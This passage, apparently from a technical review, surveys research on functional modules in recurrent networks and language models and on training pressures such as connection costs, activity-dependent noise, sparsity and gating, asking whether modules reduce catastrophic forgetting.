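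The units fell into about 15 clusters, each made up of units with similar scores. In two of the tasks, the network received two stimuli and had to ignore one. One group of units varied mainly in the first task, another mainly in the second, and a third in both. Removing the first group ruined only the first task, and removing the second ruined only the second task. Removing the third group damaged performance on all the decision tasks. The modules therefore corresponded more to steps shared between tasks than to whole tasks.

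Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, examined what such clusters do in networks trained on 15 tasks. To remember a direction, a network used a ring of stable states, one for each direction. Its activity moved to the state for that direction and stayed there until it was time to respond. Several memory tasks reused the same ring. Researchers call a reusable pattern like this a dynamical motif.

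Removing a cluster disrupted the tasks that used its motif and had little effect on the others. For example, removing the cluster for delayed responses affected only tasks with a delay before the response. As a control, Driscoll and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks across 48 combinations of settings. Task groupings were much more similar among trained networks, so they came from learning and not just from the inputs or the architecture. Networks nearly ten times larger still shared motifs across tasks, so a shortage of units probably doesn't explain the sharing.

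The activation function strongly affected whether clusters of units appeared. In the 2019 experiment, which tried 256 combinations of settings, more than 80% of the networks with ReLU or a smooth version of it had over five clusters. About 80% of the networks with tanh (which levels off at −1 and 1) or a version of tanh that turns negative values into zero had only two clusters, the fewest the method allowed.

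Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings of tasks in tanh networks, but spread over directions that combine many units. They argue that a network keeps computations apart by giving them patterns of activity at right angles to each other. If activations can be negative, two such patterns can share units, as in (1, 1) and (1, −1). If activations can't be negative, two patterns are at right angles only when no unit is active in both, as in (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each pattern needs its own units. This explains ReLU and tanh well, but it may not be complete, because the version of tanh without negative values also tended to produce only two clusters.

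The shared motifs also let networks learn some new tasks without forgetting old ones. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on 14 tasks, froze it, and taught it the fifteenth by training only the weights from a new input that signals that task, which is 256 weights in a network of 256 units. Performance on the old tasks can't change, because the new input is off during those tasks.

The new task was to remember a direction and then point the opposite way. Networks that had previously learned only two tasks, which together contained the necessary motifs, learned it about as well as networks trained on all 14. Networks without the "opposite" motif learned it much more slowly. For two other tasks with unusual motifs, this method worked less well than training the whole network. A rare skill made of familiar parts may therefore be easy to add, but one that needs a new computation probably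 requires changes inside the network.

### Communities of weight matrices in language models

In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) looked for modules in three versions of Llama with about 7 billion weights each. They treated each weight matrix, such as one of the four attention matrices in a layer, as a single unit, so each unit contained millions of weights.

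They took 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and had ChatGPT choose which of 53 cognitive skills each question required. They then pruned the model separately for each set, using gradients to estimate which weights mattered. The importance of a matrix for a set was the share of its weights that pruning kept, multiplied by one minus the change in accuracy. For example, if pruning kept 75% of a matrix's weights and cut accuracy by 0.2, the matrix's importance was 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6.

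The researchers combined the two sets of results to link each skill to each matrix. They then built a network of matrices, in which two matrices had a strong connection if they were important for the same skills. They divided this network into communities with the Louvain algorithm, which searches for groupings with a high Q. Matrices in the same community tend to be important for similar skills, but they aren't necessarily wired together in the model.

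The communities of matrices had significantly different mixtures of skills. But when the researchers grouped the skills by the matrices they used, the groups did not match human categories such as memory, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement, stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 however much of the model they pruned.

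To test whether the communities were useful, Bhandari and colleagues fine-tuned the models on questions that matched a community's skills. They trained either the community's matrices, the same number of other matrices chosen at random, or all the matrices, and compared the results with the original model. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Training the community's matrices changed their weights the most but was no more accurate than training the random ones.

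However, the random choice was a poor control because each replacement was the same kind of matrix, only one or two layers away, and neighbouring layers may do similar work. The result shows that the exact layer hardly mattered, but a distant layer might have done worse. The experiment also measured accuracy only on the matched questions, so it doesn't show which choice would best preserve old skills.

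### Larger models and finer groups

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, published in August 2026, Han, Andreas and colleagues found clearer modules by looking at individual neurons. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights, using 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

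Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers scored each feed-forward neuron by

$$\text{attribution}_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,g_i$$

where $z_i$ is its activation on each version and $g_i$ is how fast the model's preference for the right answer changes with that activation. A neuron was "major" if it responded to the difference between the problems and the answer depended on its response. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons.

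They measured overlap as the number of neurons two tasks shared divided by the number that either task used. This overlap averaged 12.9% within domains and 3.0% between them. If each task has 1,000 top neurons, two tasks share about 229 within a domain and 58 between domains, compared with 1 if neurons were chosen at random. The domains are therefore distinct but far from separate, and even two tasks in the same domain have mostly different top neurons.

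For the functional test, the researchers disrupted the top neurons for one task while the model performed a different task. They replaced each neuron's activation with the one it would have had on the alternative version of the problem.

| Domain of the disrupted neurons | Drop in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Drop in accuracy on tasks elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | under 0.5 |
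| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 |

Within a model, every task's group contained the same number of neurons, so group size can't explain the pattern. Setting the activations to zero or to their averages gave similar results. An algorithm that grouped tasks by their shared neurons also nearly recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

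Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary and prompt formats, which could explain the overlap. Seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template. Han and colleagues found that similarity in meaning between prompts did not account for all of the overlap. They also ran the test on GPT-2, an early model that could not solve the reasoning tasks. The test separated language from reasoning, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other. This is useful evidence, but GPT-2 is also much smaller, so the comparison doesn't isolate the ability to reason.

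The scoring method also scores specialised neurons higher. Like the influence score for rare-word neurons, it gives zero to any neuron whose activation stays the same, so freezing only the top-scoring neurons would leave general-purpose ones unprotected.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable But Not Detachable*, found a more mixed result in three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. They measured each neuron's average absolute activation in four domains and calculated each domain's share of the total. A neuron equally active in all four domains would have a share of 25% in each. When the domains were school subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons had a share above 60% in any domain. When they were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons did, depending on the model.

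The researchers then switched off the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for each domain and subtracted the effect of switching off the same number of random neurons. For languages and code, the loss in the matching domain rose by an average of 1.82 to 3.37, depending on the model, while the average effect on other domains was close to zero. In Mistral-7B, switching off the Chinese neurons raised the loss on Chinese by 8.58 and the loss on English by 0.013. An increase of 8.58 makes the correct next token about 5,000 times less likely on average.

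Switching off the neurons for a school subject reduced accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 points more than switching off random neurons, and on other subjects by 3 to 8 points. Armstrong and colleagues call this pattern flat. That seems a little strong, but the pattern is much less selective than the one for languages. They suggest that modules form where the training text divides into different tokens. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, whereas biology and physics questions share most of their words.

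In their experiments, switching off only a few neurons steeply increased the damage to Chinese and Spanish, while damage to English rose most slowly in all three models. The researchers infer that English is spread throughout the network. If this pattern holds more widely, the most common behaviours may have no compact core to freeze, while some less common ones do. But four domains are too few to separate the effect of frequency from other causes, such as Chinese having its own script or English also appearing in code and mathematics.

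A group of neurons can also support behaviours that its label doesn't mention. Switching off the code neurons cut accuracy on school mathematics problems by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons, even though the problems were in English. Han and colleagues likewise found that mathematics and code shared many neurons. Overwriting the code neurons in a model that never writes code could therefore make it worse at mathematics.

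### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from the size of the parts being examined. A weight matrix serves so many behaviours that averaging over it can hide specialised neurons. Studying whole neurons can also hide specialised weights because, as Csordás and colleagues point out, two tasks may use the same neuron through different incoming weights. The neuron then looks shared, although an engineer could change one task's incoming weights without changing the other's.

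Armstrong and colleagues ranked neurons by activation, while Han and colleagues also used the gradient. Activation alone may have missed modules for school subjects, since Shilov and colleagues found many more working groups in Llama-3.1-8B when their score included a gradient. Armstrong's and Han's teams also used different tasks and models of different sizes. Running both scores on the same models and tasks would show which difference matters.

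Overlap between tasks probably explains why some networks reuse functions and others don't. The two additions had separate inputs and outputs, and the network learned addition twice. The memory tasks shared stimulus inputs, outputs and most of their steps, and networks reused the same ring of states.

Some methods also return clusters even when the data have none. *K*-means, a common algorithm, divides units into as many groups as the researcher requests. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes choosing the best number of clusters between 2 and 20 for a network trained on five tasks, so the analysis could not have found that there were none. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that divides the neurons of Qwen2.5-3B into 10, 15 or 20 modules, as requested. Modules for programming, mathematics and writing appeared at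 all three settings, which is some evidence that the groups are meaningful. But a large programming module in the 10-module split became several smaller ones in the 20-module split, so the number of modules reflects the researcher's choice rather than a property of the model.

Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their clusters. The cut-off between clusters was arbitrary, and they merged neighbouring ones for two of the removal tests.

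A better method tests whether there are any clusters at all. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports that, in recordings from each of two brain areas, the neurons' response patterns differed significantly from randomised patterns that had no clusters. The same test would work on an artificial network. If shuffled activations produce clusters as distinct as the real ones, an engineer has no reason to freeze one cluster and train another.

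## Training pressures that produce modules, and whether they reduce forgetting

Ordinary training produces clear modules only in some networks, so researchers have tried adding pressures that encourage them. Three claims are easy to confuse: that a pressure produces modules, that modules help a network handle new inputs, and that modules reduce forgetting. Most recent experiments support the first claim but do not test whether modules reduce forgetting.

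### A cost on connections

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, tested whether networks forget less when connections are penalised. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly copies the best networks in a population with small random changes. Each network controlled a simulated animal that had to learn what to eat. In summer it saw four foods every day, two nutritious and two poisonous. After five days, winter began, with four different foods. The seasons alternated for three years, so an animal that remembered the summer foods through the winter made fewer mistakes. The poisonous foods were different in each lifetime, so animals could not inherit the knowledge of which foods to avoid.

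Evolution set the wiring, and the weights then changed during the animal's life:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, m_i\, a_i\, a_j$$

Here $a_j$ and $a_i$ are the activations of the sending and receiving neurons, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The signal $m_i$ comes from "modulatory" neurons. When $m_i$ is zero, the connections into neuron $i$ don't change, so a network could in principle learn in one module while leaving another unchanged.

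Selection favoured performance alone in 100 runs, and both performance and fewer connections in another 100. The table gives medians, on a scale where eating everything scores 0.5 and choosing perfectly scores 1.

| | Performance alone | Performance and few connections |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Connections, out of 150 possible | 82 | 35.5 |
| Modularity score Q | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Score if learned weights are reset every season | 0.91 | 0.91 |
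| Score without modulatory neurons | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The networks with a connection cost knew both seasons' foods at once more often, and they forgot a smaller share of what they had learned. They did not forget a season's foods significantly fewer times, but they had also learned more.

To check whether memory explained the higher score, Ellefsen and colleagues evolved networks whose learned weights were reset after each season, and the advantage of a connection cost disappeared. But resetting also raised the score of networks without the cost from 0.78 to 0.91, which suggests that what they learned in one season had been interfering with learning in the next. Networks with the cost scored only 0.03 higher when they kept their learned weights than when the weights were reset. Most of the original gap may therefore come from easier new learning rather than better retention.

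Modular wiring was not enough by itself. Without modulatory neurons, the networks with a connection cost had a Q of 0.33, higher than any in the table, but scored only 0.72. They had no way to confine learning to the right connections.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of modularity from those of sparsity, since the connection cost produced both, and sparsity was more closely related to performance than Q was. Comparing equally sparse networks with different Q scores would help separate them. The networks had only 27 neurons, and each season's foods had their own inputs, which made the two skills unusually easy to keep apart.

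### Confining learning to one region

In 31% of the runs with a connection cost, the network had a separate module for reward signals, compared with 4% of the runs without the cost. But Velez and Clune (2017), in *Diffusion-based neuromodulation can eliminate catastrophic forgetting in simple neural networks*, point out that none of these networks had the separate modules for summer and winter that the theory called for. The idea that such modules protect old skills was therefore still untested.

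Velez and Clune used a simpler version of the food task, in which the two seasons shared inputs but had separate outputs. They gave every neuron a position and placed two sources of a simulated chemical on opposite sides of the network. The left source was active only in summer and the right one only in winter, so each season's learning was limited to connections near the active source.

After each season, the networks were tested on whether they knew both seasons' foods. Over 80 simulated lifetimes, networks with chemical sources knew both a median of 395 times without a connection cost and 381 times with one, out of about 400 possible. Networks with ordinary modulatory neurons scored 84, with or without the cost. A network that always forgets the other season would get the same score, because both seasons happened to have the same rule in 14 of the 80 lifetimes, and each lifetime had six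 seasons.

A connection cost therefore did not reduce forgetting in this version of the task. Velez and Clune suggest that the task was so easy that networks did well enough without the cost. That might explain why scores during learning were similar, but there was still plenty of forgetting to prevent.

The chemical sources produced separate summer and winter modules, and forgetting almost vanished. But the researchers had placed the sources by hand and linked each one to a season, so they had effectively chosen where the network would store each skill. In early trials, they had difficulty evolving the placement instead. The modules formed because learning was already confined to different regions, so the result is better evidence for selective updating than for modular wiring.

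### Noise that grows with activity

In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) used noise to produce modules under standard gradient descent. Their network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output had to be a different function of its own input. The network could solve this with four separate channels, or by mixing the inputs in early layers and unmixing them later. Ordinary training gave mixed solutions.

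The researchers then added random noise to each unit's activation $h$ during training, with a variance proportional to $|h|^\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0$ the noise is the same size for every unit, and the network stayed mixed. Four separate channels formed with $\alpha = 1$, which resembles the firing of real neurons, and with $\alpha = 2$.

To count the channels, they measured how similar the units in each layer were in their incoming weights, then calculated the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these similarities. Each fully separate group of units gives one eigenvalue of zero, so a layer with four modules has four eigenvalues near zero, followed by a jump to the fifth.

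Noise in unit $j$ reaches unit $i$ in the next layer through the weight $W_{ij}$, so its mean squared effect there is proportional to $W_{ij}^2|h_j|^\alpha$. Adding this up over all connections gives a penalty that can replace the noise:

$$L_{\text{WA}} = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i,j} W_{\ell,ij}^2\,|h_{\ell,j}|^{\alpha}$$

where $\ell$ is the layer. With $\alpha = 2$, a unit's average penalty is the square of its capacity in Mobahi and Bartlett's sense. Training with this penalty and no noise also produced four channels.

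A small example shows why the type of noise matters. Suppose a layer carries two signals, $a$ and $b$, and only one is present at a time, with size 1. Two units could carry one signal each, with activations of 1 and 0, or they could carry the mixtures $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, with both activations of size 0.71. Each unit's outgoing weights have length 1 in both cases.

| Noise | Penalty, separate units | Penalty, mixed units |
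|---|---|---|
| Same for all units (α = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Variance grows with activation (α = 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Variance grows with squared activation (α = 2) | 1 | 1 |

With $\alpha = 0$, the penalty is ordinary weight decay, which depends only on the weights and doesn't favour separate units. With $\alpha = 1$, the penalty is larger for mixing. Modules appeared in this case even in a linear network, whose units have no activation function.

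The tie in the last row fits their finding that linear networks trained with $\alpha = 2$ stayed mixed. Networks with a leaky version of ReLU did separate. Qian and colleagues explain that a mixed network must cancel out the irrelevant inputs at each output, and noise makes the cancellation inexact. They could derive the penalty's effect only approximately for such networks, but they correctly predicted that it would be weaker with activation functions that level off, such as tanh.

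Stronger noise produced clearer modules but larger errors on test data. The main experiments used a noise strength that roughly balanced the two.

Modules also required a great deal of data. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, the network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input makes no difference. For $D$ independent functions, Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples needed grows roughly as $D\,m^D$, where $m$ is the number needed along one input. If $m$ is 5, going from four functions to eight multiplies the number of examples by 1,250. This is discouraging for rare behaviours, which supply few examples, but the experiment did not test them directly, since every function was in use on every input.

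Qian and colleagues mention less forgetting as a reason to want modules, but they did not test whether modules reduce it. A researcher could test this with their four-function network by changing one function, continuing training, and measuring the error on the other three.

### Competition between groups of units

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) divided a layer of 512 units into four modules that competed for each image. They kept the module with the largest overall activation on and set the other three to zero, so the classification error trained only the winning module in that layer.

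Left alone, one module could win every image. To prevent this, the researchers turned the modules' activations into probabilities $q$ and added a second loss:

$$L_{\text{route}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H\big(q(x_i)\big) - H(\bar q)$$

$H$ is entropy, which is zero when one module has all the probability and largest when the modules share it equally. $B$ is the number of images in a batch, and $\bar q$ is the module probabilities averaged over those images. The first term rewards a clear choice for each image, and the second rewards using all the modules.

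With two modules and two images, sending each image to a different module gives a loss of 0 − 0.69 = −0.69. Sending both to the same module gives 0, as does splitting each image equally between the modules. The loss doesn't use the class labels, which affect training only through the classification error.

On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100 it was 48.9%, compared with 47.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Related classes, such as different kinds of dog, went to the same module about three times as often as expected by chance. On the ImageNet photographs, the mutual information between module and class rose from 0.04 to 0.65. This measure is zero if the module gives no information about the class, and at most 1.39 with four modules.

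The removal test was less convincing. In networks with competition in two layers, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that usually won it, then removed the modules one at a time. For comparison, they divided an ordinary network into blocks and assigned each class to its most active block.

| Network | Layer | Accuracy lost on the module's own classes | Accuracy lost on other classes |
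|---|---|---|---|
| With competition | second | 22.4 points | 11.4 points |
| Ordinary | second | 32.2 points | 21.6 points |
| With competition | third | 27.3 points | 9.2 points |
| Ordinary | third | 19.9 points | 13.1 points |

In the second layer, the difference between own and other classes was 11.0 points with competition and 10.6 without. Competition made the damage clearly more selective only in the third layer. A module can therefore carry a lot of information about an image's class without mattering much more to that class than a block of an ordinary network does.

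Rossigneux and Haroun did not test forgetting, and their method might not prevent it. If training continued on new images, the balance term would spread them across all four modules, so every module would change. Sending new images to a spare module would require dropping that term or measuring balance over old and new data together.

The same term makes it unlikely that a rare behaviour will get its own module. If four modules each handle about a quarter of the images, a behaviour needed on 1% of images has to share a module with more common behaviours.

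### Sparsity in a network with five tasks

Weight penalties can also separate functions within a network. The group lasso made pruning more selective in Michaud and colleagues' networks. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) used the simpler L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of each weight and pushes unneeded weights towards zero.

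The network received two seven-digit binary numbers, $a$ and $b$. It learned to calculate $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ at the same time, keeping the last seven binary digits of each answer. The researchers then deleted one weight at a time and measured how much each answer changed. For each task, they selected the quarter of the weights in each matrix that had the largest effect on the answer.

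They also scored how specialised each weight was. If $p_r$ is task $r$'s share of the weight's total effect, counting only tasks that selected the weight, the score is

$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - \tfrac{1}{5}}{1 - \tfrac{1}{5}}$$

A weight that serves one task scores 1, one that serves two tasks equally scores 0.375, and one that serves all five equally scores 0. Weights with larger effects count more in the average over a layer.

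The median score in the third hidden layer was 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a moderate one. The first layer stayed much less specialised, probably because all five tasks take the same two numbers as input. Penalising squared weights instead gave less specialisation in the deeper layers.

When the researchers kept only the weights selected for one task, that task worked nearly as well as in the full network and the others got worse. But the separation was limited. In a related experiment with the same penalty, relative accuracy (where 1 matches the full network) was at most about 0.16 to 0.19 higher on the chosen task than on the other four. The gap was small partly because accuracy counts individual binary digits, and guessing gets many of them right.

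Shi and colleagues compared each group of weights with the full network it came from, so these scores don't show how much the penalty lowered accuracy. Sharing one network across tasks may itself lower accuracy. In a shorter set of runs, one network trained on all five tasks averaged 76% accuracy, while five separate networks averaged 87%.

The researchers also gave one task five times the weight of the others in the loss, which is similar to making that task more common. The effects followed no simple rule. Emphasising $ab$ or $a(a+b)$ improved all five tasks, while emphasising $a^2$ or $b^2$ improved the emphasised task but made the others worse on average.

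All five tasks were present throughout training, so the experiment did not directly test forgetting. A follow-up could freeze the weights selected for four tasks, retrain the rest on a new task, and compare the result with that of freezing the same number of random weights. The shared first layer would be the most likely source of damage, since many of its weights serve several tasks.

### Modules and unfamiliar inputs

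Qian and colleagues tested whether modules help a network generalise, but they built the modules by hand. They trained networks on a bell-shaped function of two inputs, using only examples in which both inputs had the same sign. Networks with a separate module for each input were almost as accurate when the signs differed, while networks without this separation did much worse. But two or three of every twenty modular networks learned a different function, which fitted the training examples but failed on inputs with different signs.

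This supports building in modules that match the structure of a task. It doesn't show that modules produced by noise would generalise as well. The researchers instead tested how well networks trained with their penalty resist noise. With enough training data, these networks made smaller errors under noise than networks trained with weight decay.

Shi and colleagues tested whether a network's parts could be reused by taking the weights selected for addition and those selected for multiplication, then feeding the result of $a+b$ into the multiplication part together with $a$. With a moderate penalty, the combined parts calculated $a(a+b)$ at least as accurately as the full network, without retraining. However, the researchers chose how to connect the parts, and the original network had already learned this calculation. Recombining parts also worked without the penalty, although the parts were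 much larger.

### Gates that choose a module

Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, studied a network that forms modules and also learns when to use each one. Its output is

$$y = \sum_p c_p W_p x$$

where each matrix $W_p$ is a possible module and the number $c_p$ is its gate. Gradient descent trains both, but the gates change about 40 times faster than the matrices. Extra penalties keep the gates from going negative and hold their total size near 1.

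The network learned two tasks that alternated in blocks, without being told which task was active or when it changed. If $y^*$ is the correct output, each matrix changes at a rate proportional to

$$c_p\,(y^* - y)\,x^\top$$

so a gate near zero protects its matrix. With gates of 0.98 and 0.02, the first matrix learns 49 times as fast as the second. Once a matrix fits one task well, the error when that task returns pushes its gate open quickly. The other matrix then has less time to change, which makes both more specialised.

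At first, the network relearned each task by changing both matrices. After several blocks, each matrix matched one task and barely changed, and the network adapted to a task switch by changing its gates. A version with slow gates and no gate penalties kept overwriting its matrices.

This is direct evidence that modules and gates together can reduce forgetting, although the network still briefly made errors after each switch. It also learned some new tasks faster. After training on three tasks, it adapted quickly to sums of two of them.

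The main experiments had as many matrices as tasks, and the tasks required orthogonal outputs. Sandbrink and colleagues extended the method to a nonlinear image network, but only for two tasks, both digit classification. They also found that explicit gates were not essential, since a faster learning rate and similar penalties on the second layer of a fully connected linear network with two layers of weights had the same effect.

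The method depends on tasks arriving in long blocks, and switching got faster with practice. A rare task would give the network little practice, so its matrix would still be small when the task returned. The error would then open the task's gate slowly, leaving more time for training to overwrite the other matrix. Repeating the experiment with one task limited to a few short blocks would show whether a rare skill gets its own module, and whether that module survives long stretches of training on the common task.
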